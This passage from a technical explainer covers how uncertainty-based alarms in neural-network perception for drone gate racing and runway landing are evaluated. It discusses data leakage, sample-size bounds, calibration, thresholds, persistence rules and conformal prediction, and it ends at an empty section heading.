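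The random gate shifts in the experiment by Arnez and colleagues produce hazardous views without anyone composing the images. The eight gates start evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 8 metres. According to *Quantifying and Using Uncertainty in Deep Learning-based UAV Navigation*, each gate moved up to 1 metre towards or away from the centre and up to 2 metres in height at the milder setting, and up to 1.5 and 3 metres respectively at the stronger setting.

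Small shifts in a gate's position can change the number of visible gates. When a drone passes through one gate facing along the circle, the centre of the next gate is 22.5 degrees to one side and the centre of the gate after that is at 45 degrees. If the drone's camera covers 45 degrees on each side, the farther gate is centred on the edge of the image. Moving that gate 1.5 metres outwards brings its centre into the image, at about 40 degrees, while moving it 1.5 metres inwards puts its centre outside the image, at about 51 degrees.

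Height has a similar effect. Neighbouring gates on the original circle are about 6.1 metres apart, so a height difference of 3 metres puts the next gate about 26 degrees above or below the drone. A camera with a narrow vertical field of view could miss it.

The shifts also make ordinary one-gate views less familiar, so the one-gate images should come from the same altered tracks to isolate the effect of the number of gates. A simulator allows a closer comparison, because a designer can fix the camera and background and render the scene with no gate, one gate and two gates. These images show whether the gates themselves change the score. Images from actual flights are still necessary, because they show the views the drone encounters.

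### Keeping similar images together

Leakage occurs when information from the training data reaches the test data, for example when the two contain nearly identical images. Splitting video frames at random almost always causes it. Bosello and colleagues recorded 120 frames per second, so a drone flying at 10 metres per second moved about 8 centimetres between frames. After a random split, many test frames would have a near-copy in the training data.

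Leakage can distort an uncertainty alarm's measured rates of both false alarms and missed hazards, and the two effects may not cancel out. Familiar one-gate images may get unusually low scores, which hides false alarms that would occur on a new track. Near-copies of empty training views can also get low scores, which makes the alarm appear to miss more hazards than it would elsewhere.

Dario and colleagues split their data by runway because images of the same runway are too similar to divide randomly between subsets. They used 6,410 images of 22 runways for training, 1,458 images of 5 other runways for validation, and 2,212 images of another 79 runways for testing.

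Bougacha and colleagues split their images by airport, with about half of the airports for training and half for testing. When an airport has several runways, this is safer than splitting by runway, because one image may show two runways. A split by runway could then put one image of the pair in the training data and another in the test data. For drones, the equivalent is to keep all images from the same flight in either the training or the test data or, for a stricter test, to do this for all images of the same track layout.

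### How many images are enough

If an alarm misses a hazardous view with probability p, the probability of no misses in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The table shows this bound for tests with no misses and with one miss.

| Independent hazardous images | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
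|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

A perfect result on one of Arnez and colleagues' subsets would therefore still be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1.5%. If a drone meets one hazardous view after each of eight gates and misses are independent, a 1.5% miss rate gives it an 11% chance of at least one miss per lap, compared with 0.8% at a miss rate of 0.1%.

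The same bound applies to false alarms. If 200 one-gate images raise no flag, the false alarm rate could still be 1.5%. At 30 frames per second, that would be a false alarm about every two seconds on average, though the alarms would tend to come in bursts.

These bounds assume independent images, and consecutive frames are far from independent. A rough correction for groups of m similar images is

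n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the outcomes are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose 200 empty views consist of ten clips with 20 frames each, and ρ is 0.9. They are then worth about 11 independent images, and a test with no misses only shows that the miss rate is below about 24%.

Large video datasets can therefore contain few separate events. The six autonomous race-track flights of Bosello and colleagues lasted 278 seconds in total, or about 33,000 frames. But each flight had three laps of a seven-gate track, so the six flights contain only 126 gate passages, many of them along nearly the same path.

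The same question applies to the runway test set of Dario and colleagues. With no misses on 2,212 independent hazardous images, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.14%. If all images of the same runway had the same outcome, only 79 results would be independent and the bound would be 3.7%. The right figure depends on how much outcomes vary between images of the same runway. Adding runways would narrow this range much faster than adding images of the same ones.

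### Why fog cannot replace a second runway

Developers often test alarms on artificially degraded images because such images are easy to make. Dario and colleagues applied five effects to their 2,212 test images (added brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise), using each effect at three strengths. This gave 33,180 degraded images, and every one still had exactly one labelled runway.

Corrupted images are useful for testing an alarm against bad weather or a faulty camera, but the corruption does not change the number of targets. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) points out that the usual corruptions are designed to preserve the correct label. A foggy image of one runway still has one right answer, whereas a clear image of two parallel runways may have two plausible ones. Even if very thick fog hid the runway completely, the image would keep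 its label and count as a difficult view of one runway instead of a view with no runway.

Good results on fog may not carry over to ambiguous scenes either, because Weiss and colleagues found that the detectors best at one kind of input tended to be worse at the other.

### Generating ambiguous images

Weiss and colleagues call an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero given everything the image shows. This depends on the task and not on the model, so a poor classifier may be uncertain about a clear image, and another may assign high confidence to a single class when the image is truly ambiguous.

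Ambiguous images can be scarce in ordinary test sets. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 images on which a classifier was most uncertain, out of 10,000 handwritten digits. They picked the 18 that seemed most ambiguous to them, and only a few of those were clearly so. They therefore developed a method to generate more:

1. Train an autoencoder on two classes, such as the digits 3 and 8. Its encoder compresses each image into a point on a plane, and its decoder turns points back into images.
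2. During training, push the two classes into separate clusters, for example around (−3, 0) and (3, 0), so that few training images lie between them.
3. Choose points between the clusters and decode them into new images. Favour areas where a small movement changes the image a lot, which makes the results more varied.
4. Use another network, trained alongside the autoencoder, to estimate the probability of each class.
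5. For the test set, keep only images whose two probabilities differ by at most 0.25, so that the likelier class has a probability of at most 62.5%.

They generated 10,000 test images and 20,000 training images of handwritten digits this way, and the same numbers for pictures of clothing. Classifiers trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits ranked the more likely label first for only 53% of the ambiguous test images, but ranked it in the top two for 98%. This is expected when two answers are almost equally good.

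For classifiers trained only on ordinary digits, the figures were 42% and 64%, because the images were unfamiliar to them as well as ambiguous. Training on the mixture removed most of the unfamiliarity and left mainly the ambiguity. The empty gate views need a similar comparison between a perception model trained with such views and one trained without them.

Weiss and colleagues also avoided using an uncertainty score to select their images. They criticise an earlier dataset for doing so, because a score that helps to choose the test images may have an unfair advantage or disadvantage in the test. They found that 37% of that dataset's supposedly ambiguous images had unambiguous labels. Similarly, if a designer searches flight recordings for high-uncertainty frames and keeps those with two gates, the subset will leave out the two-gate views on which the alarm fails.

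Weiss and colleagues reviewed 300 generated images per dataset and found a few failures, such as an obvious 0 whose label split the probability between 0 and 1. They also noted that real ambiguity is impossible between most pairs of clothing types, so many of the generated clothing images could never occur in practice.

They leave continuous outputs, such as steering commands, to future work, and their method might not transfer directly to gates. Bonatti and colleagues found that moving between the encodings of two very different gate images produced a smooth series of intermediate images and gate positions. A point halfway between "gate on the left" and "gate on the right" would therefore probably decode into one gate near the centre. Placing a second gate in the simulator is simpler. The planning program can then compute the correct command for each gate, which gives the image two acceptable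 answers.

### Errors in an existing test set

Even a widely used test set can violate its own definition. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined a benchmark that tests object detectors on unknown objects, those from classes outside their training data. Its test images were supposed to contain no known classes, so every detection on them counted as a mistake that an uncertainty score should flag.

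People or parts of people appeared in 106 of these images, dining tables in 142, and other known classes in 4. Many tables had gone unnoticed because the labels covered the food and cutlery but not the table underneath. When a detector correctly found a person or a table, the benchmark counted the detection as wrong, so flagging that correct result made the score look better.

A subset of views without gates could fail in the same way if designers treat every image without a gate label as empty. Such an image may show the edge of a gate whose corners are all outside the frame, or a distant gate that nobody labelled.

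The benchmark's two measures used only the scores of detections, so they also ignored images in which the detector found nothing. For one detector trained on driving scenes, 59% of the images in one test set produced no detection above its confidence threshold. The measures therefore covered about 40% of that set and did not penalise the detector for missing every object in the rest.

Montoya and colleagues automatically removed images with labelled known classes, then inspected the rest by hand. After adding new images, they had 7,767 images in six subsets, grouped by how closely the unknown objects resembled the known classes. They also added measures that compare detections with the labelled unknown objects. On average, the methods they tested correctly identified about 14% of the unknown objects in the most similar group and between 3% and 9% in the least similar. The older measures had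 shown little difference between similar and dissimilar objects.

The new measures depend on complete labels, so an unlabelled unknown object can still distort the result. For missing targets, errors must also be counted per image, because an empty view may produce no detections. A test that counted only detections would not record a miss if the alarm failed to go off on such a view.

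## What the drone gate experiment found

Arnez and colleagues presented their gate experiment in 2022. They asked how uncertainty about the encoding affects the control networks' uncertainty estimates, whether passing it to those networks helps the drone fly, and whether it could reveal scenes that threaten the mission. The experiment built on a 2021 position paper by Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, *Improving Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Aerial Navigation*, which proposed giving a control network a distribution of possible encodings instead of one. In early tests, this made the drone's control more robust in out-of-distribution conditions.

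### The encoder and the control networks

The drone's perception model is the encoder of a variational autoencoder. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each of the ten numbers in the encoding. The software then draws each number at random from a Gaussian with that mean and variance.

*Quantifying and Using Uncertainty in Deep Learning-based UAV Navigation* gives the training loss for an image x showing a gate with position and orientation ξ:

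L = (α/2)‖x − x̂‖² + (γ/2)‖ξ − ξ̂‖² + β KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))

Here x̂ is the reconstructed image, ξ̂ is the network's estimate of the gate's position and orientation, and α, γ and β are fixed weights. The first two terms penalise errors in the image and in the gate estimate. The third keeps each encoding close to a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

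Arnez and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained the control networks on its output, so the encoder could not learn from the empty views in the control flights.

The encoder's own variance does not capture epistemic uncertainty, because the encoder has only one set of weights. The full version therefore adds the 32 dropout runs.

### Five versions of the system

Arnez and colleagues compared this full version, M0, with four simpler ones:

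| Version | Dropout in the encoder | Encodings per image | Control networks | Predictions per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Yes | 32 | 5, each predicting a mean and a variance | 160 |
| M1 | No | 32 | 5, each predicting a mean and a variance | 160 |
| M2 | No | 1 | 5, each predicting a mean and a variance | 5 |
| M3 | No | 32 | 1, predicting only a command | 32 |
| M4 | No | 1 | 1, predicting a mean and a variance | 1 |

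M1 and M3 draw their 32 encodings from the Gaussian that the encoder outputs in a single run. M4 is the simplest version that predicts a variance. It produces one Gaussian for each velocity, so its prediction for a velocity cannot have two peaks, however ambiguous the view is.

### Results on the gate subsets

Arnez and colleagues ran the versions on their three gate subsets. For each subset and each of the four velocities, they plotted the distribution of the standard deviations at the control output. M0 gave higher standard deviations than the other versions, and its values varied less within each subset.

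Higher standard deviations alone do not make a better alarm. Suppose they average 0.2 metres per second on one-gate views and 0.4 on empty views, with a Gaussian spread of 0.1 in each group. A threshold of 0.3 then gives a false alarm on 16% of the one-gate views and misses 16% of the empty ones. If another model's values are all 0.2 higher, the best threshold moves to 0.5 and both error rates stay the same.

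The smaller variation within each subset could be more useful. If the spread in this example fell from 0.1 to 0.05 and the averages stayed at 0.2 and 0.4, both error rates would drop to about 2%. But the gain would disappear if the averages also moved closer together. Arnez and colleagues describe their comparison as qualitative and give no figure for how well the scores separate the subsets.

### Results on single images

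The more striking results come from three single images, one for each kind of view, which Arnez and colleagues ran through M0.

For the image without a gate, both the encodings and the predicted velocities varied widely. The velocities tended towards the usual right turn, but still varied enough to give a high control score.

On the image with two gates, the predicted means and standard deviations for sideways velocity each formed two peaks. In *Quantifying and Using System Uncertainty in UAV Navigation*, the workshop version of the study, Arnez and colleagues also found two peaks in the rate of turn on a two-gate image.

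Arnez and colleagues attribute the peaks to the varied encodings. A control network predicts only one Gaussian for each encoding, but its predictions for 32 encodings can fall into two groups, so even a single control network could produce two peaks. But the workshop paper describes its two-gate image as out-of-distribution, so some of the variation may have come from an unfamiliar view instead of the second gate.

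These examples show that uncertainty can respond to missing and multiple gates, but not how often it does. Even if the two-gate image had been chosen at random, one success in one attempt would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with two peaks appearing on only 5% of such images. Images chosen as illustrations are even weaker evidence. The subset of 200 images with several gates could have given a better estimate, but Arnez and colleagues do not report how many of those produced two peaks.

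### Calibration

A model's uncertainty is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. For example, the correct command should fall inside the model's 90% interval about 90% of the time. For a Gaussian prediction, that interval extends 1.64 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Arnez and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which summarises the mismatch across probability levels and is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

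The table shows this error on the control validation data, along with the average number of gates passed in simulated flights.

| Version | Calibration error | Gates passed, milder shifts | Gates passed, stronger shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 0.00700 | 19.77 | 9.22 |
| M1 | 0.00129 | 17.67 | 6.0 |
| M2 | 0.00136 | 17.33 | 4.0 |
| M3 | 0.05709 | 8.33 | 5.0 |
| M4 | 0.00050 | 15.16 | 4.38 |

M4 had the best calibration, and M0's calibration error was 14 times as large as M4's. Arnez and colleagues attribute the difference to the dropout encodings, which vary more than the encodings used to train the control networks. Calibration error increases when intervals are too wide as well as when they are too narrow, so extra variation on familiar views can make calibration worse.

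Arnez and colleagues mistakenly write that M2 had the worst calibration, because its control network was deterministic and could not learn the noise in the data. M2's control networks do predict a variance, and its error in the table is only 0.00136. The explanation fits M3, which has the largest error and whose only measure of uncertainty is the variation among its 32 commands.

A well-calibrated model can still fail to provide a useful alarm. Suppose a model predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second for every image, and its errors over the whole dataset follow a Gaussian of that width. The model is perfectly calibrated by this measure, but its uncertainty score is the same for every image, so no threshold can separate hazardous views from clear ones.

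Rare hazards also have little effect on an average over the whole dataset. If 2% of the images are hazardous and the correct command falls outside the 90% interval on all of them, overall coverage drops only from 90% to 88.2%. Arnez and colleagues did not measure calibration separately on the three gate subsets.

### Gates passed

The flights took place in AirSim, a flight simulator. Each of the two noise levels (milder and stronger gate shifts) had six randomly altered versions of the eight-gate track. A flight could pass at most 32 gates, or four laps.

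They write that each version flew three times on each track, while the workshop version of the paper gives two flights per track. The averages fit three flights per track. M0's averages of 19.77 and 9.22 correspond to totals of 356 and 166 gates in 18 flights, but no whole number of gates in 12 flights gives either average.

M0 passed 30% more gates than M4 under the milder shifts and more than twice as many under the stronger ones. M4's better calibration did not help it fly better because the drone followed only the predicted means, while calibration also depends on the variances. Doubling all of M4's variances would ruin its calibration without changing the drone's path.

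The two tests also used different conditions. The validation images came from the same flights as the control networks' training data, while the test tracks had shifted gates. Arnez and colleagues suggest that M4 did fairly well with the milder shifts because they resembled the variation in its training data.

Comparing pairs of versions gives some idea of what helped:

- **Dropout in the encoder (M1 to M0)** raised the average from 17.67 to 19.77 gates with the milder shifts and from 6.0 to 9.22 with the stronger ones.
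- **Using 32 encodings instead of one (M2 to M1)** made little difference with the milder shifts, but raised the average from 4.0 to 6.0 with the stronger ones.
- **Using five control networks instead of one (M4 to M2)** raised the average from 15.16 to 17.33 with the milder shifts, but lowered it slightly with the stronger ones, from 4.38 to 4.0.

With the stronger shifts, the gains came from varying the encodings, not from adding control networks. This fits the idea that unfamiliar views disrupt the encoder first, though the experiment used only six tracks per noise level.

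M3 did worst with the milder shifts, which Arnez and colleagues take as a sign that learning to predict uncertainty improves flight. The predicted variance can affect the flight path because it influences training. But M3 passed more gates than M2 and M4 with the stronger shifts, so the benefit was not consistent.

Arnez and colleagues call the difference between M0 and the other versions "not significant", but they report no statistical test and no measure of how much the flights varied. They think M0 gained little because the drone followed the average prediction even when the predictions had two peaks. In the workshop version of their paper, M0 passed many more gates with a different rule for choosing the command.

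Even M0 averaged little more than one lap out of four with the stronger shifts. An alarm's value depends on how many failures began with an empty or ambiguous view and whether the uncertainty rose beforehand, but the gate counts do not show either.

### Overlapping scores and missing error rates

Arnez and colleagues advise against building a simple alarm from these results, because the overlap between the scores could cause false alarms and missed hazards.

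Arnez and colleagues add that predictions with several peaks may need more than one range. Suppose half of the predicted standard deviations for an image are near 0.1 and half are near 0.5. Their average is 0.3, which is close to none of the predictions. A system that flags averages above 0.4 would not flag this image, even though half of the predictions exceed 0.4. The researchers conclude that a safe system needs more than simple rules about confidence values.

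The study did not set an uncertainty threshold, so it has no detection rate or false alarm rate. It also includes no real flights. Real flights would add motion blur, changes in lighting and cluttered backgrounds, which could raise uncertainty on harmless one-gate views and increase the overlap.

Arnez and colleagues could have estimated the missing error rates without new flights. They had the 600 subset images and the trained networks, so they could have set a threshold on half of the images and counted the errors on the other half. That second half would have included 100 images of each kind, enough for a rough estimate.

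### Later work

Later projects built a working alarm from the uncertainty estimates. *Improving Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Aerial Navigation* (2023) presents work by CEA, the French research organisation that employs Arnez. CEA observed the networks' uncertainty in risky situations and used the results to write rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on signals over time. For example, a rule could require that uncertainty never stay above a limit for more than one second. The drone hovers, lands or keeps flying with its neural networks, depending on whether the rules hold. CEA's description gives no error rates for these rules.

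CEA-List, a CEA institute, describes a broader safety supervisor in *A safety supervision environment for autonomous systems*, which Arnez's *news* page dates to July 2024. It tested the supervisor on the gate-flying drone in AirSim. The supervisor combines the navigation networks' uncertainty with information about the surroundings, including the distance to any people, which another neural network estimates with a depth camera. This account also gives no false alarm or detection rates.

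In the 2023 paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Neural Network Latent Space Uncertainty*, Arnez, Radermacher and Terrier measured error rates for a related alarm, meant to detect driving images from dirty camera lenses. They ran part of an image-labelling network 32 times with dropout and computed the entropy of each number in the resulting encodings. They used 140 clean and 140 dirty training images to estimate how common different entropy values were in each group, then applied Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a new image was dirty.

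At a setting that caught 90% of the dirty images, the detector raised false alarms on 16% of the clean ones. The false alarm rate was 40% with a single entropy value for the whole encoding and 50% with a score based on distance from normal encodings. Because the test included only 60 clean images, the detector's true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 28%.

When Arnez and colleagues used the single entropy value, some dirty images had very high entropy and others very low entropy. An alarm that flags only high values would miss the low-entropy ones. Their detector can also flag unusually low entropy because it is trained on both clean and dirty images. The same method could be trained on the gate subsets, but its results on dirty lenses do not show how it would perform there, because dirt makes an image look abnormal, while a second gate can appear in a clear image.

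Later studies by the same group and others also addressed different problems. *Latent Representation Entropy Density for Distribution Shift Detection* (Arnez, Montoya Vasquez and colleagues, 2024) extended the entropy method to standard tests of out-of-distribution detection, where it performed about as well as the best existing methods and required less computation than other Bayesian approaches. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) predicted unsafe drone states with up to 74% precision (the share of warnings that were correct) and 87% recall (the share of unsafe states detected), but did not group the scenes by number of targets.

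No published detection or false alarm rate for the three gate subsets has been found. Fabio Arnez's publication list on dblp, a computer science database, includes his 2023 doctoral thesis, on monitoring neural network uncertainty in automated navigation, and papers up to 2025. None of the titles mentions gate views or the number of targets.

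## Choosing an alarm threshold and counting the errors

When the scores of ordinary and hazardous scenes overlap, the designer who sets the threshold τ has to decide which errors to accept. The usual procedure starts with false alarms:

1. Decide what share of ordinary scenes may raise a flag.
2. Score the ordinary scenes in the validation data and set τ so that only this share lies above it.
3. Keep τ fixed and count the misses on each hazard subset separately.
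4. Repeat the count on the separate test set without changing τ.

Suppose the tolerable rate is 5% and the designer has 200 one-gate views. If the designer sets τ at the 191st lowest score, nine views score above it. A new view of the same kind then has a 10 in 201 chance of raising a flag, just under 5%.

A threshold set on training images may give more false alarms than intended on new ones. Dario and colleagues set the limits of one runway monitor this way. The monitor measured four properties of each image, such as brightness, and rejected the image if any of them was extreme compared with the training data. If each limit excludes 1% of the training images, the four together exclude at most 4%. On test images of other runways, some of them outside the operating conditions, the monitor wrongly rejected 15%.

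Theory can also supply a threshold if the predicted variances are reliable. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, a check from satellite navigation, to a network that locates points on a runway. The check needs more measurements than unknowns. For example, four runway corners give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two coordinates are left for checking.

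The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners. It then squares the remaining error in each coordinate, divides each square by the predicted variance and adds up the results. If the errors are Gaussian and the predicted variances are correct, the sum exceeds 9.21 in 1% of ordinary cases, so τ = 9.21 gives a 1% false alarm rate. But if the errors were twice as large as the network predicted, the false alarm rate would be 32%.

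### Overlapping scores and rare hazards

Suppose scores follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 for ordinary scenes and 2 for hazardous ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Researchers often summarise such a score with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of hazards detected against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a random hazardous scene scores higher than a random ordinary one. It is 0.5 for a useless score, 1 for a perfect one, and about 0.92 in this example.

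A working alarm uses only one point on that curve. A 5% false alarm rate requires τ = 1.64, and the alarm then misses the 36% of hazardous scenes that score below this threshold. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% raises τ to 2.33 and the share of missed hazards to 63%. The area under the curve does not show these miss rates because it also averages over thresholds with far more false alarms than an operator would accept.

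When hazards are rare, most of the alarm's flags can be false. Suppose 2% of frames are hazardous, so that 10,000 frames include 200 hazardous and 9,800 ordinary ones. At τ = 1.64, the alarm flags 128 of the hazardous frames and 490 of the ordinary ones, so only 128 of its 618 flags, about 21%, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of hazardous and ordinary frames, 93% of the same alarm's flags would be correct. The share of correct flags in a balanced test is therefore a poor estimate of the share in operation.

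### Why each hazard needs its own count

A single miss rate for all hazards can hide a much higher rate for one of them. Suppose empty views have a mean score of 3 and two-gate views a mean of 1, again with a standard deviation of 1. At τ = 1.64, the alarm misses 9% of the empty views and 74% of the two-gate views. If the hazard set contains 900 empty views and 100 two-gate views, the pooled miss rate is only 15%.

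Dario and colleagues' runway monitor shows the same effect on degraded images. Across all 15 combinations of corruption and strength, it detected 82% of the images on which the network failed. It detected every failure under strong noise but only 16% of failures under one medium-strength blur.

### What the error measures count

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that describe an alarm's effect on the whole system. They give each outcome a safety score S and a mission score M, which measures progress on the task. Averaged over all scenes, the measures are:

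- Safety gain = S with the alarm − S without it
- Residual hazard = S with perfect perception − S with the alarm
- Availability cost = M without the alarm − M with it

In the simplest version, every flag on a hazardous frame prevents one unit of harm and every false alarm reduces progress by one unit. The three measures then become shares of all frames. The table shows them for the 10,000 frames from the example above.

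| Measure | Question | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | How many ordinary frames raise a flag? | 490 of 9,800 (5%) |
| Miss rate | How many hazardous frames raise no flag? | 72 of 200 (36%) |
| Recall | How many hazardous frames raise a flag? | 128 of 200 (64%) |
| Precision | How many flags are correct? | 128 of 618 (21%) |
| Safety gain | How much hazard does the alarm remove? | 128 of 10,000 (1.3%) |
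| Residual hazard | How much hazard remains? | 72 of 10,000 (0.7%) |
| Availability cost | How much useful operation does the alarm prevent? | 490 of 10,000 (4.9%) |

A low residual hazard can therefore mean either that the alarm works well or that hazards are rare, and the miss rate distinguishes the two cases.

The result also depends on what counts as a hazard. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, scored monitors on the same driving images using two definitions. The object detector missed at least one object in roughly four images out of ten, but it missed a car directly ahead in only about one in 200. A monitor that flags every missed object would therefore raise many flags unrelated to that collision risk.

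The definition of residual hazard needs to change for missing and multiple targets. Guerin and colleagues assume that the system behaves safely whenever its perception is perfect. Their comparison with perfect perception therefore leaves out the hazard that arises when the system correctly perceives two gates. A designer could instead compare with the safest available action, such as hovering until the choice of gate is clear.

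Counting frames can also understate how much false alarms disrupt a mission. In a simulated test of emergency braking for pedestrians, Guerin and colleagues found a 6.5% loss of availability when they counted wrongly flagged frames, but an 80% loss when they counted lost driving time, because the first flag stopped the car for the rest of the run. False alarms can even reduce safety, for example when a drone that has to make an emergency landing rejects the only safe site in view.

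For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues recommend evaluating the alarm as part of the system. In a simulator, researchers can replay the same scenarios with and without the alarm and count the failures it prevented and the unnecessary interventions.

### From frames to hours

A false alarm rate that seems low per frame can be unusable in operation. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a 1% false alarm rate means 1,080 wrongly flagged frames an hour. An aircraft flying at 140 knots covers the last 3 nautical miles of its approach in about 75 seconds, and about 22 frames would be wrongly flagged in that time.

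Limiting the alarm to one wrongly flagged frame an hour requires a false alarm rate of about 0.0009%. With the overlapping scores above, τ would have to be 4.28, and the alarm would miss about 99% of the hazardous frames. An alarm for continuous use therefore needs either scores that overlap much less or a rule that combines several frames.

### Time windows and persistence

Flagged frames tend to come in bursts. If the frame after a flagged one is also flagged 90% of the time, the 1,080 flagged frames form about 108 bursts averaging ten frames each. If the frames were independent, nearly all 1,080 would be separate alarms. The rate per frame is the same in both cases, so a designer also has to report the number of separate alarms.

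The designer can group frames into time windows, such as one second each, and count a window as flagged if any of its frames is. This merges most bursts of high scores into one or two alarms. It adds no delay if the system raises the flag at the first high score, but a window is more likely than a single frame to contain a false alarm. With 30 independent frames per window and a 1% false-alarm rate per frame, 26% of windows would contain one. The designer therefore has to set τ again using whole windows of ordinary flight.

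The software can also average the scores in a window before comparing them with τ. Averaging four independent frames halves the standard deviation of the score. In the example with means of 0 and 2, the miss rate at 5% false alarms falls from 36% to 1%. Waiting for three more frames adds only 0.1 seconds. However, if the same background raises or lowers the score in all four frames, averaging removes none of that variation.

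A persistence rule raises the alarm only after the scores of several consecutive frames exceed τ. If frames are independent and τ = 1.64, requiring three high scores in a row instead of one reduces the false alarm rate for a group of three frames from 14% to about 0.01%. But a hazard that lasts only three frames would raise the alarm 26% of the time instead of 95%.

Requiring an alarm to persist for several frames helps much less when false alarms come in bursts. Of the 108 bursts an hour, about 87 last at least three frames and would still raise an alarm. Requiring 30 frames would leave about five but delay each warning by almost a second. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 9.7 metres in that time, more than the 6.1 metres between neighbouring gates on the circular track.

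### A hazard that lasts several frames

The acceptable delay depends on how long the system can tolerate a perception failure. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) works this out for a self-driving car approaching a stopped car in city traffic. A neural network checks data from a laser range sensor for vehicles ten times a second. A separate tracker keeps a record of each vehicle and drops it only after the network misses it nine times in a row.

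When the tracker loses the stopped car, the self-driving car may stop braking and speed up. At 40 km/h, it should start to brake gently about 35 metres from the stopped car. Salay and colleagues used a physical model and simulations to find that the shortest interruption that makes a collision unavoidable lasts 0.48 seconds, or about five frames, and starts 19.65 metres from the stopped car. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, nine for the tracker to lose the car and five for the interruption.

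The hazard here is a whole sequence of missed frames. A single miss is harmless, and flagging each one would interrupt the drive for no benefit. A test should therefore count each approach to a stopped car once, and count the warning as successful only if the flag comes early enough for the car to brake. In the worst case, the flag must come less than 1.4 seconds after the first miss, so a persistence rule of three frames could work but a rule of 14 could not.

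The chance of such a sequence depends heavily on whether the misses are independent. The network missed the car ahead in 5.2% of uncrowded test frames, with an upper bound of 6.7%. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If each frame had an independent 6.7% chance of a miss, the chance of 14 or more misses would be about 1 in 87,000. If the network instead missed the same 6.7% of cars in every frame, for example because they had an unusual shape, the chance would be 6.7%. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that independence is unrealistic for unusual cars.

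The case also shows how a small subset can dominate the estimated risk. Only 67 test frames showed crowded scenes. Their miss rate was slightly lower, at 4.5%, but the small sample raised its upper bound to 11%. Still assuming independence, the estimated chance of 14 misses was therefore about 180 times higher than in uncrowded scenes.

Salvi and colleagues reuse this case with a camera but score each image separately, counting any miss of the car ahead as hazardous. This method is cautious and easier to test, but it cannot show whether a warning would come in time. For the gate drone, an equivalent event might be flying without a visible gate for longer than is safe.

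### Fixing the miss rate instead

The procedure so far fixes the false alarm rate and accepts whatever miss rate results. Conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranking, can do the reverse. Suppose a designer has n hazardous scenes for calibration and wants the alarm to miss at most a share ε of new ones. The threshold τ is the k-th lowest hazardous score, where

k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. The alarm flags every scene that scores τ or higher. If a new hazardous scene comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that it falls below τ is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than ε. With 200 hazardous scenes and ε = 5%, τ is the tenth lowest score.

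*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a driver warning system and a robot that grasps objects. In the driver warning system, a model predicts where nearby cars will move, and the alarm goes off when the predicted distance is too small. The method needs at least 19 hazardous examples to keep the miss rate within 5%. With fewer, it can meet that bound only by flagging everything. Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 examples, and in many of their tests the false alarm rate was below 1%.

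This few examples are enough because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected, and a particular set can give a worse alarm. With 19 independent examples, there is a 38% chance that the alarm's true miss rate is above 5%. To show with 95% confidence that a finished alarm misses no more than 5% of hazardous scenes, the designer would need to test it on 59 such scenes without a single miss.

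The method also sets no limit on false alarms. In the example with means of 0 and 2, a 5% miss rate requires τ = 0.36, which flags 36% of the ordinary scenes. A score that contained no information about hazards would satisfy the same bound by flagging 95% of all scenes.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to drones, including a camera-guided drone that has to fly through a gate in simulation. A person watches recorded flights and stops each one when it first looks unsafe. The software stores the drone's state at that moment, or features of the camera image, and later raises an alarm when the current state or features are similar enough to a stored example. The score therefore measures similarity to past failures rather than the model's uncertainty, although the ranking argument would work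 for either.

Feldman and colleagues' guarantee applies to whole flights. At most a share ε of the flights that become unsafe do so without any alarm. If 52% of flights would crash and ε is 20%, at most about 10% of all flights crash without a warning. But the guarantee does not require the alarm to come early, and a false alarm near the start of a flight that later fails also counts as a warning. To gain time, they suggest labelling a state several steps before the failure as unsafe.

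Conformal methods in runway detection have so far addressed a different error, in which the detector finds the right runway but places the box around it inaccurately. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses them to enlarge the box so that it contains the true runway at a chosen level of reliability. If the runway is out of view, there is no true box to contain, and enlarging a box around the wrong runway does not correct the mistake.

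### Scenes that the calibration data did not cover

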